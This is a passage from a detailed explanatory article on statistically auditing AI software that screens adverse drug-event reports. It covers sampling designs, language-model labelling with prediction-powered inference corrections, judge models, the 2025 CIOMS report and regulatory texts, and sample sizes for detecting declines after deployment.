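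When the team made the simulated scores less accurate, the interval widened by 27% and then by 63%, but the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth. That is reassuring about scores that are merely noisy, but even the worst simulated scores were centred on 0.5 for true violations, so very few violations scored near zero. The simulation did not include a more worrying case for a safety centre, an unfamiliar way of describing a seizure that its classifier always scores near zero.

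Choi and colleagues grouped answers by the confidence, from 1 to 100, that the language model stated. They knew the right answers to all 8,000 questions in their main test, so they could simulate each audit 5,000 times and compare the estimates with GPT-5.5's true accuracy of 80.5%. With 200 labels, the typical error was 2.5 percentage points when each group's share of the sample matched its share of the answers, and 4.6 points when every group got the same number of labels. By the usual formula, plain random sampling would give an error of about 2.8 points with 200 labels and would need about 250 to reach 2.5 points. The equal split was worse than ignoring confidence because most of the answers were in a few groups, and it used too many labels on the small ones.

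An equal split does better at the centre because misses are much more common near the threshold. Reading 300 reports from each group gives a standard error of about 93 missed events, compared with 180 for 600 unflagged reports drawn at random. But the auditor shouldn't shift the sample much further towards reports near the threshold. Neyman allocation with the true miss rates would put 61% of the readings in the low-score group, where a single miss has the greatest effect on the estimate.

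### Labels from a language model

Pinterest labels about 10,000 to 100,000 items a day in each policy area. People could not keep up, so a language model applies the written policy to each sampled item. Dobi and colleagues report that this cuts the cost per 1,000 labels by about 95%. In the company's internal tests, the model's F1 score was within about 0.5% of the human reviewers' score.

Those figures do not show that the labels are good enough to measure something rare. A language model's false positives can outnumber the real events, just as human reviewers' can among unflagged reports. Suppose 100 of 100,000 items are violations (a prevalence of 0.1%), and the labeller has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. It finds 90 of the violations and wrongly marks about 100 of the other items. More than half of the 190 marked items are therefore false positives, and the measured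 prevalence is nearly twice the true one, although the labeller is right 99.9% of the time. Missing half the violations would only halve the estimate, whereas at a fixed false positive rate, the relative error from false positives grows without limit as the event gets rarer.

A company may overlook this problem if the model does well on a test set. In one policy area, the models' false positive rates on Pinterest's expert-labelled test set ranged from 2.7 percentage points below a single human reviewer's to 4.5 points above. Since a rate cannot be negative, the human's must have been at least 2.7%. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a 2.7% rate would produce about 27 false positives for every real violation. The test set probably contains many borderline items, so rates on ordinary content should be much lower, but the test set can't show whether they are closer to 0.1% or 0.01%. At this prevalence,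 a 0.1% rate would produce about one false positive for every real violation, and a 0.01% rate about one for every ten.

Pinterest therefore also has people check items from the daily sample, weighted in the same way. Its rule of thumb is to correct the estimate once the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or 0.01% when the measured prevalence is 0.1%. To rule out a higher rate with the zero-error formula, people would have to check about 30,000 violation-free items and find that the model marked none of them.

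The choice of model also matters. In the same policy area, different models' recall ranged from 14 percentage points below the single human reviewer's to 4 points above. Dobi and colleagues consider it essential to check again after every model update.

A safety centre could avoid most false positives by having people read every report that the language model marks. A model with the same error rates, run on all 97,500 unflagged reports, would mark about 277, including 180 of the 200 events that the classifier missed. People could find those 180 events by reading the 277 reports, which would take about 46 hours. The centre would still not know how many events both the classifier and the language model had missed, for the same reasons that applied to people and the model in the parallel run.

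### Correcting the labels with a human sample

Prediction-powered inference combines a model's labels for every report with human labels for a random sample. The estimate is the share of reports that the model marks, plus the average difference between the human and model labels in the sample:

estimate = mean(model label, all reports) + mean(human label − model label, sample).

If the language model marks 277 of the 97,500 unflagged reports, the first term is 0.28%. In the human sample, the difference is −1 for a false positive, +1 for an event that the model missed and 0 when the labels agree. This difference averages −0.08%, so the two terms add up to 0.2%, the true rate. The human sample corrects the model's errors on average, however bad the model is. Song and colleagues point out that survey statisticians have long used the same calculation under the name "difference estimator".

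A bad model can make the estimate less precise, though. The human sample has to measure the model's errors, and if these are more common than the event, measuring the event directly takes fewer labels. If people label only a small share of the reports, the method helps only when Var(f) is less than 2Cov(Y, f), where f is the model's label and Y is the human one. A newer version, PPI++, multiplies the model's labels by a number between 0 and 1, chosen to minimise the estimate's uncertainty. If the model's labels are uninformative, this number shrinks towards zero and the estimate relies on the human labels alone.

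The table applies this to the 97,500 unflagged reports. Both language models have a recall of 90%. The last two rows compare the number of human labels needed for a given precision with the number needed without any model.

| | False positive rate 0.1% | False positive rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the model marks | 277 | 1,153 |
| Reports it labels wrongly | 117 | 993 |
| Human labels needed, original method | 59% | 490% |
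| Human labels needed, PPI++ | 42% | 86% |

If a model wrongly flags one in 100 event-free reports, the original method would cost nearly five times as much as human labels alone. Even the improved version would save only 14%.

These savings assume a large human sample. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that with few human labels, PPI++ can do worse than using those labels alone, because its multiplier is itself an estimate. PPI++ helps only if the correlation between model and human labels exceeds a threshold, which is 1/√(n − 2) for normally distributed data with n human labels. With 100 labels, the threshold is about 0.1, and both models in the table have correlations well above it.

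Labels for rare events, however, are far from normally distributed. If people read 500 random unflagged reports, there is a 55% chance that they agree with the better model on every one. If they do, the correction and its estimated error are both zero. The auditor would then report 277 missed events, 77 too many, with no apparent uncertainty from the human sample. By the zero-error formula, the model could still be wrong on about 580 reports. An auditor should rely on the usual interval only when the human sample contains a reasonable number of disagreements. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference (2026)* comes with software for choosing the number of human labels in advance.

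The method also requires the human-labelled sample to be random; otherwise, the auditor must weight each difference by the inverse of its selection probability. The sample must not overlap with the reports used to develop the model. Song and colleagues call this overlap "double-dipping", and it covers tuning and model selection as well as training. If the centre tries ten instructions on 500 labelled reports and keeps the best, it needs new labelled reports for the correction.

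*Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) combines score-based sampling with this correction. The method chooses the next item for people to label from those the model is least sure about, but every remaining item keeps at least a fixed fraction of its chance under random sampling, which prevents extreme weights. The method can also retrain the model after each label. Coverage was close to the stated level in most tests on eight datasets. The method sometimes did better than plain random sampling and sometimes worse. The team's first formula for the interval could make it too narrow with few labels, so they added a correction for this.

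Most of this work estimates averages, while a safety centre usually wants recall. If the centre treated the better language model's labels as the truth for its whole file, its software's recall would appear to be 85% instead of 90%. With the worse model, recall would appear to be 59%. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (Zou, Witten and Williamson, 2026) extends the method to recall and false positive rates. They calculate recall from the model's labels on both the whole file and the human-labelled sample, then use the difference to adjust the recall calculated from the human labels. They tested this on simulated data and on wine ratings.

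### When a model judge saves human labels

Choi and colleagues used human labels differently, only to measure how often a second model, the judge, is wrong. The judge then assesses a large number of answers, and the auditor corrects its results with the Rogan-Gladen formula. The team asked whether this takes fewer human labels than simply checking a random sample of answers. If θ is the share of correct answers, s the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and α the share of wrong answers that it accepts, the number of labels needed for direct checking divided by the number needed to calibrate the judge is

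η = θ(1 − θ)(s − α)² / [θ√(s(1 − s)) + (1 − θ)√(α(1 − α))]².

A judge saves human labels only if η is above 1, and η depends most on the term s − α. For example, a judge that accepts every answer from a model that is correct 80% of the time is also right 80% of the time, but its judgements are useless because s and α are both 1, which makes η zero.

Eight models judged each other's answers, which gave 56 pairs. On the main test, only six pairs had an η above 1. The highest was 1.45, for GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time when it judged GPT-5.5, but η was 0.25, so calibrating it would take four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. On a second test, with 1,000 questions about images, no pair had an η as high as 1. GPT-5.5 accepted 84% of the correct answers on that test but also 40% of the wrong ones.

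Even these results somewhat favour the judges. The formula assumes that the auditor can pick the best mix of correct and incorrect answers for calibration, but nobody knows which answers are correct until people have read them. It also leaves out the cost of running the judge. With that cost included, the best pair saved money if a human label cost more than about $0.09, and the sixth-best only if it cost more than $21.55. Ten minutes of a drug-safety professional's time on a report costs at least a few dollars, so the model's price would usually matter less to a safety centre than its errors.

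The formula also works for missed events if θ is the share of unflagged reports that contain one, s is the language model's recall and α is its false positive rate. With a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, η is 1.6, and using the language model saves more than a third of the human labels. At a false positive rate of 1%, η is 0.16, and calibrating the language model takes about six times as many human labels as having people review reports directly. Finding enough missed events to measure the language model's recall would take many more.

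### Three ways to spend 1,000 reviews

Suppose the centre can pay for 1,000 human reviews, about 167 hours of reading, and its staff have not yet read the flagged reports. The simplest plan is to review a random sample of 1,000 reports from the whole file. The sample would contain about 20 true events, of which the software would have flagged 18. Estimated recall would be 90%, with a two-sided 95% Wilson interval from 70% to 97%. Only about 25 of the 1,000 reports would be flagged, so the sample would also give a poor estimate of precision.

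The auditor could instead read 400 flagged and 600 unflagged reports. The precision estimate is then accurate to within about 4 percentage points. The 600 unflagged reports contain 1.2 misses on average. If the experts find one, the auditor would estimate about 160 missed events in the file and a recall of 92%. But the one-sided 95% upper bound is about 770 missed events, so recall could be as low as 70%, or about 65% after also allowing for uncertainty in the number of correct flags. For recall, this plan is slightly worse than the random sample, which includes more unflagged reports (975).

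The third plan uses the classifier's scores to choose reports for review: 400 flagged reports, 300 near the threshold and 300 with low scores. The experts typically find 12 misses near the threshold and none among the low scores, which gives an estimate of 180 missed events and a recall of 91%. The zero-error formula gives an upper bound of 0.99% on the miss rate in the low-score group. With 93,000 reports in that group, this bound allows more than 900 missed events, over 45 times the true number.

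| 1,000 reviews | Typical result | Estimated recall | Standard error | One-sided lower bound on recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 18 of 20 events flagged | 90% | 6.7 points | 74% |
| 400 flagged, 600 unflagged | One miss | 92% | 8.1 points | 70% |
| 400 flagged, 300 near-threshold, 300 low-score | 12 misses near the threshold, none among low scores | 91% | 4.2 points | 62% |

For simplicity, the last two bounds use 1,800 as the number of correct flags, and the last one also uses 180 as the number of near-threshold misses. The plan that uses the scores has the smallest standard error but the weakest guarantee. Reviewing the reports near the threshold determines how many events the software narrowly missed, but it leaves fewer reviews for the other 95% of unflagged reports.

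To show with 95% confidence that the low-score group contains no more than 100 misses, the auditor would have to read about 2,800 of its reports and find no misses, which would take some 460 hours. If the group contained 20 misses, a sample of that size would have only a 55% chance of including none of them. Even if the auditor found no misses, the lower bound on recall would be about 87%. If staff read all the flagged reports in their normal work, the centre could use 850 of the 1,000 reviews for low-score reports and 150 for reports near the threshold. Finding no misses in the low-score sample would then put recall at 78% or more.

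Scores therefore make the estimate more precise, but the low-score group determines what the auditor can guarantee, unless the auditor is willing to trust the scores. An auditor who believed the scores were accurate probabilities could add them up and estimate 20 misses in that group without reading any reports. Assuming only that misses never become more common as the score falls would not help, because finding no misses in 300 reports from the top of the low-score group would still allow a miss rate of 1% throughout the group.

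The first belief needs strong evidence. In Choi and colleagues' test with images, all eight models were overconfident, the best calibrated by 10 percentage points and the worst by almost 60. Those figures measure confidence that language models state in words, and a classifier trained on labelled reports may do better. But a score of 0.0002 is hard to check, because even if it is right, the auditor would expect to find only one event in 5,000 such reports. *Low-Shot Validation (2021)* notes that few methods for reducing the number of labels needed to test a classifier are designed for very rare categories and very small budgets.

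A language model could read all 93,000 low-score reports, which would make the centre less dependent on the classifier. With a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the model would mark about 111 reports. People could review these in less than 20 hours and confirm 18 events that the classifier missed. If the centre knew that the model detects at least half of such events and misses them independently of one another, it could conclude with 95% confidence that the low-score group contains no more than about 50 events. This is a much tighter bound than people would get by reading 2,800 reports.

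The centre would have to check that the language model recognises half of the true events with low scores, and a random sample contains almost none of these events. Mohl and colleagues assumed a recall of 50% for their AI scanners when they calculated that about 120 clean records would rule out a flaw rate of 5%, but the scanners' performance varied a lot between tests, kinds of flaw and models. To measure the language model's recall, the centre could borrow confirmed events from other organisations, as Barrett and colleagues did for duplicates, with the same risk of bias.

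## The 2025 CIOMS report and regulators: how much review after deployment

A centre that audits software before launch tests it on the reports it has at the time. After launch, the mix of reports changes, vendors update their models and staff rewrite their language-model prompts. The centre has to keep checking, even though it adopted the software to reduce reading. A CIOMS working group with members from regulators, drug companies and research organisations spent more than three years on advice about AI in drug safety, including this problem. It published its report on 4 December 2025, according to CIOMS's *Working Group XIV*.

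### From full review to samples

CIOMS recommends matching the amount of human review to the harm that an undetected error could do. An organisation should consider how much a decision depends on the software's output and what would happen if that output were wrong. For example, missing some duplicate reports in a very large database has little effect on patients, but recognising a very serious side effect late, when many people are taking the drug, could be disastrous.

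The working group takes its terms for the human role from the European Commission's ethics guidelines. "Human-in-the-loop" means that a person can intervene in every decision the software makes. "Human-on-the-loop" means that people help design the software and monitor its operation, but do not check each decision. The safety centre's staff are in the loop for false alarms, because they read every flagged report, but only on the loop for missed events, which do more harm, because they read just a sample of the unflagged reports.

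Before launch, the organisation chooses its performance measures and acceptance criteria, and writes down what would justify more or less review later. A period of intensive observation, which the working group calls "hyper-care", starts straight after launch. People may then check a high percentage of the outputs. If results stay good, they can gradually check less often, check fewer outputs or check each one less thoroughly. Whenever someone modifies the software, reviewers should give priority to samples that test the change.

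If performance drops, human review expands again. CIOMS gives the example of software that decides whether a case is serious. If it fails to recognise some serious cases, people could review every case it has classed as non-serious until the organisation has understood and dealt with the problem. The organisation can also retrain the software on recent or difficult examples, or withdraw it if repairs don't work or cost too much.

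### No sample size or error limit

The chapters on risk, human oversight, validity and governance give no sample size, error limit or timetable for any of these steps. CIOMS says AI changes so fast that a prescriptive document would soon be out of date. The right amount of review also depends on the difficulty of the task, the type of software, how well it performs and the risk if it fails. A month before publication, Durand (2025) described the report in *CIOMS Working Group XIV Upcoming report on AI in pharmacovigilance* as a broad framework and "not a detailed technical guide". The working group expects clearer and more consistent advice as organisations gain experience.

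These are good reasons not to set one number for everyone. For example, the Mayo Clinic laboratory's six-monthly check of 84 cases would reveal almost nothing about the centre's missed events. But they are weaker reasons for leaving out a method for choosing a sample size. The formulas that connect sample size to the chance of noticing a problem are decades old and apply to any software. The report could have included a worked example showing how long a given monthly sample takes to reveal a decline.

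One of the report's case studies shows why organisations need this help. By July 2025, a regulatory agency had screened more than 30 million old reports for duplicates and was processing about 8,000 new ones a day, too many for people to confirm the results. CIOMS notes that the agency did not yet have a solid quality-assurance plan and was considering periodic audits. Reviewers can correct duplicate groups they come across in their normal work, but these cover only a small part of the data.

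### Binding rules and advice

Regulators' staff helped write the CIOMS report, but their views are not necessarily those of their agencies, and the report is not binding. Most other texts on AI in drug safety are also advisory.

| Text | Date and status | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacovigilance law | In force | Binding, whether or not a company uses AI |
| EU AI Act | Adopted in 2024, with duties starting in stages | Binding, but the duties depend on the risk category |
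| Industry validation framework | 2021 | Advice |
| European Medicines Agency (EMA) reflection paper | Final, September 2024 | Advice |
| FDA guidance on AI in regulatory decisions | Draft, January 2025 | Advice, even once final |
| CIOMS report | Final, December 2025 | Advice |
| Joint FDA and EMA principles | January 2026 | Advice |

The EMA expects the company that markets a medicine to validate its AI tools, monitor and document their performance, and include them in its pharmacovigilance system. The agency pays particular attention to tools that could affect patients' safety or substantially influence a regulatory decision. It accepts that companies may use AI more flexibly in pharmacovigilance than elsewhere, for example to score the severity of reports. When CIOMS published its report, the EMA was planning more guidance that would cover pharmacovigilance.

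The FDA's draft sets out seven steps for judging whether a model is credible enough for a particular use. A company defines the question and the model's role in answering it, assesses the risk, then plans, carries out and documents tests before deciding whether the model is adequate. The FDA considers the risk highest when the model works alone and a wrong decision could cause serious harm. It also wants companies to keep the model credible throughout its lifetime.

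The draft may not apply to every detector, because the FDA excluded AI that a company uses only for operational efficiency, and a company could argue that sorting reports qualifies. But the exclusion seems a poor fit for a detector whose unflagged reports nobody reads, because if the detector misses reports of a new side effect, the FDA will receive incomplete evidence about the drug.

The two agencies therefore agree that riskier uses need more scrutiny, but CIOMS's summaries of their texts give no sample size for continuing review. The joint principles of January 2026 move further towards a common approach. The 2021 industry framework predates ChatGPT and is now mostly useful as history.

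Binding law affects the centre's choice less directly. Pharmacovigilance law requires companies to collect and assess reports whatever tools they use, so a company remains responsible for a reportable event that its software missed. The EU AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems on data quality, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. CIOMS advises companies to assess case by case, with legal help if necessary, whether a tool is high-risk. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

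### What a monthly sample of 200 can detect

Suppose the safety centre receives 10,000 new reports a month, with the same proportions as in its file. The event is present in 200 of them. The software flags 250 reports and misses 20 events, a false omission rate of about 0.2%. Staff read all the flagged reports and a random 200 of the 9,750 unflagged ones. The random sample adds 33 hours of reading a month.

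Then the software starts missing 40 events a month, twice as many as before. The false omission rate doubles to about 0.4%, and recall drops from 90% to 80%. The average number of misses in the monthly sample rises from 0.4 to 0.8, but the chance of a sample with no misses only falls from 67% to 45%. The staff could therefore find no misses in their samples for several months in a row after the change.

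The number of reviews needed to detect such a change depends on the old rate p₀ and the new rate p₁. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real change (80% power), the usual approximation is

n = (1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₁ − p₀)².

With rates of 0.2% and 0.4%, this gives about 4,000 reviews, or 20 months of samples. An exact binomial calculation gives about 4,200 reviews, with an alarm if they contain 14 or more misses. Both figures assume the centre knows the old rate precisely. If it had to estimate that rate from a launch sample, it would need about 9,200 reviews at launch and another 9,200 later.

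The centre could get an earlier warning by accepting more false alarms. If it investigated whenever a monthly sample contained at least two misses, it would notice the doubling after about five months on average, but it would also investigate about once every 16 months when nothing had changed. If it investigated only when a sample contained at least three misses, false alarms would come about once in 11 years, but it would take 21 months on average to notice a real doubling.

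Reducing review gradually makes the wait longer. The table shows how long the centre needs to complete 4,000 reviews after the miss rate doubles, and how many extra events the software misses in that time.

| Unflagged reports read each month | Hours each month | Months to complete 4,000 reviews | Extra events missed by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 333 | 2 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 167 | 4 | 80 |
| 500 | 83 | 8 | 160 |
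| 200 | 33 | 20 | 400 |

Reviewing more reports at launch still makes sense. Design faults and wrong assumptions are present from the first day, so intensive early review can reveal them, and the centre can then check for them less often. But good results at launch are weak evidence of how well the system will perform after a vendor changes the model two years later. By then, the centre may have cut its sample so far that it would take more than a year to notice a problem.

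A rule that lets a centre reduce review after a few samples without a miss is especially weak, because software can pass more by luck than by performance. If the centre reduced review after three months without finding a miss, software with a false omission rate of 0.2% would qualify for the reduction 30% of the time, and software with twice that rate would qualify 9% of the time.

The centre would do better to decide how large a decline it must detect, and how quickly, and to treat the resulting sample size as a minimum. To detect a doubling of the false omission rate within three months, it would have to read about 1,330 unflagged reports a month, which would take 222 hours a month. A sample of 200 a month is enough to detect only a much larger failure. If the false omission rate jumped to 1%, meaning the software was missing about half of all events, the centre would need around 400 reviews,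 or two months of sampling, to detect it.

### Review that corrects errors

People who check every output measure how common errors are and correct the ones they find. Two of the CIOMS case studies show that an organisation loses some of these corrections when it moves to checking only a sample.

In one example from the CIOMS report, a drug company and its vendor began using AI in 2021 to translate adverse-event reports into English. A human translator has checked every translation since the start. By the time of the report, fewer than 10% needed corrections, and the team was considering checking only a sample, with a different sample size for each language if necessary.

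Sampling would work well for monitoring these translations because errors are common. By the formula above, the team could detect a rise in the error rate from 10% to 20% by checking about 70 translations. But the translators would no longer correct the rest, so at an error rate just under 10%, nearly 100 of every 1,000 unchecked translations would go to the next stage with mistakes that translators now fix. That may be acceptable if most corrections improve the style, but not if many concern a drug's name or the outcome. CIOMS does not say which kind is more common.

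In the other case, a company tested GPT-4 on extracting information from documents about new cases. The model filled in an average of 69.4 data points per case, and people had to correct 2.4 of them, or about 3.5%. If the errors were independent, about 91% of cases would contain at least one. A company that checked only a sample of cases would let most of these errors into its database.

Even with full review, professionals in the test who started from the model's answers were an estimated 39% faster, saving about 20 minutes per case. An organisation can keep full review and still save time when software does slow work that people can check quickly. This doesn't help with the centre's unflagged reports, because checking whether a report contains an event takes about as long as screening it without software.

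### Larger samples for serious events

Since a small sample takes so long to reveal a decline, the centre could use it where a miss would do the most harm. For example, if 2,000 of the 9,750 unflagged reports each month describe a death, a hospital stay or another serious outcome, the centre could draw all 200 of its reviews from this group.

If the false omission rate among serious reports is also 0.2%, detecting a doubling of that rate would still take about 4,000 reviews. The centre would notice a problem with serious reports after 20 months and might never notice one with the others. Focusing on serious reports helps more if the centre has time to read all of them, which would take 333 hours a month. Staff would then find every missed event in those reports except the ones they overlooked themselves.

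The centre should identify serious reports using something other than the software it is checking, such as the outcome the sender entered. If it relied on a seriousness detector like the one in the CIOMS example, nobody would read the serious cases that the detector missed.

### Test cases and changes to the software

When the centre or its vendor changes the software, the centre can look for errors much more efficiently than by reading a random sample. CIOMS suggests checking a set of known inputs and outputs after each change. The centre could also run the old and new versions on the same month of reports and read only those on which they disagree. Suppose the new version no longer flags 40 reports that the old one did, of which 20 are true events and 20 are false alarms, and flags nothing new. Staff could read these 40 reports in less than seven hours and find the 20 new misses before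 the new version went into use.

This works only if the centre knows about the change and still has the old version. If a vendor runs the model on its own servers, the contract should require advance notice of updates. The centre can also run its test cases every week to check for unannounced changes. A language model may give different answers to the same question even when nobody has changed it, so CIOMS recommends measuring how stable the output is. The centre could run the test cases several times at launch to learn how much the results normally vary.

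For changes that need a full plan, CIOMS suggests that organisations might borrow an approach that the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators have described for software in medical devices. The developer lists the changes it expects to make, explains how it will test and introduce each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. The approach is most useful for regular retraining, since the centre can agree on the test once instead of negotiating it each time.

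A fixed set of test cases cannot reveal a change in the incoming reports. The software could keep finding the seizures in the test set but miss new ones that consumers describe in words it doesn't recognise. The centre therefore needs to add recent true events to the set. About 70 would be enough to detect a drop in recall from 90% to 80%, as long as the centre finds them without relying on the software. Detecting the same drop by sampling unflagged reports at random would take 4,000 reports.

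### Watching the flag rate and the input mix

The centre can also use figures it already has. If the software begins to miss 20 more events a month, it flags 230 reports instead of 250. A drop of 20 in one month could be chance, but by the same formula, the centre would detect the lower flag rate after about 37,000 incoming reports, or less than four months. Because staff read all the flagged reports, they would also see confirmed events drop from 180 to 160 a month, which is a slightly clearer sign and would take less than three months to detect.

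These counts require no extra reading, but they can't show why the number fell. If the share of reports with the event dropped from 2% to 1.8%, the flag rate would fall by about as much, even if the software worked as well as before. If the software missed 20 more events and raised 20 more false alarms, the flag rate would stay the same even though it was performing worse. Seasonal changes in reporting would also make small differences harder to see. An unusual count is a reason to read more unflagged reports, but normal counts don't justify reading fewer.

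A change in the mix of reports can lower recall even if the software stays the same. Suppose the software finds 95% of the events in reports from health professionals and 70% of those in reports from consumers. If professionals report 80% of the events, overall recall is 90%. If their share falls to 40%, recall drops to 80%. The centre can see who sent each report without reading it, so it could notice this shift within weeks. It could then recalculate recall if it had measured recall separately for the two groups at launch.

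Differences between groups can be even larger. An early version of the duplicate detector mentioned above found 77% of the known duplicate pairs in a set of vaccine reports but only 13% in a set of reports on biologics. Its developers later improved it considerably, but with that early version, a rise in the share of reports on biologics would have lowered recall sharply. The centre should therefore track language, source, product type and report length as well as who sent each report.

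CIOMS also mentions running an independent model beside the main one. For rare events, this could give the quickest warning. The hypothetical language model from the previous section, with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, would mark about 28 of the centre's unflagged reports in a normal month. Reviewers would confirm 18 missed events among them. If the main software began to miss twice as many, reviewers would confirm about 36, and the centre would probably notice within a month. Reading the marked reports would take less than eight hours.

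The centre still needs some random reviews to find events that both models miss, though 200 a month would find them slowly.

### After an alarm

If the centre followed the CIOMS example after a confirmed decline, it would read all its unflagged reports until it had solved the problem. This would take about 1,625 hours a month, or the full-time work of around 11 people. CIOMS expects automation to make the pharmacovigilance workforce smaller and less experienced, so the centre may not have that many trained readers. CIOMS also recommends a continuity plan in case the software fails, but a plan that depends on full human review is realistic only if the centre keeps enough trained readers or can bring them in quickly.

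Otherwise, staff can first read every unflagged report from the affected group, if they know which group it is, and then use a deliberately broad keyword search to choose which of the other unflagged reports to read. The centre could return to sampling after the repaired software passes a test set in advance, such as the plan that allows up to four misses in 2,000 unflagged reports.

It also has to deal with reports that arrived before the alarm. If the decline went unnoticed for 20 months, about 195,000 unflagged reports would have accumulated, containing some 400 extra missed events. Reading them all would take 32,500 hours. Running the repaired software on them would be much faster, and staff would need to read only the newly flagged reports.
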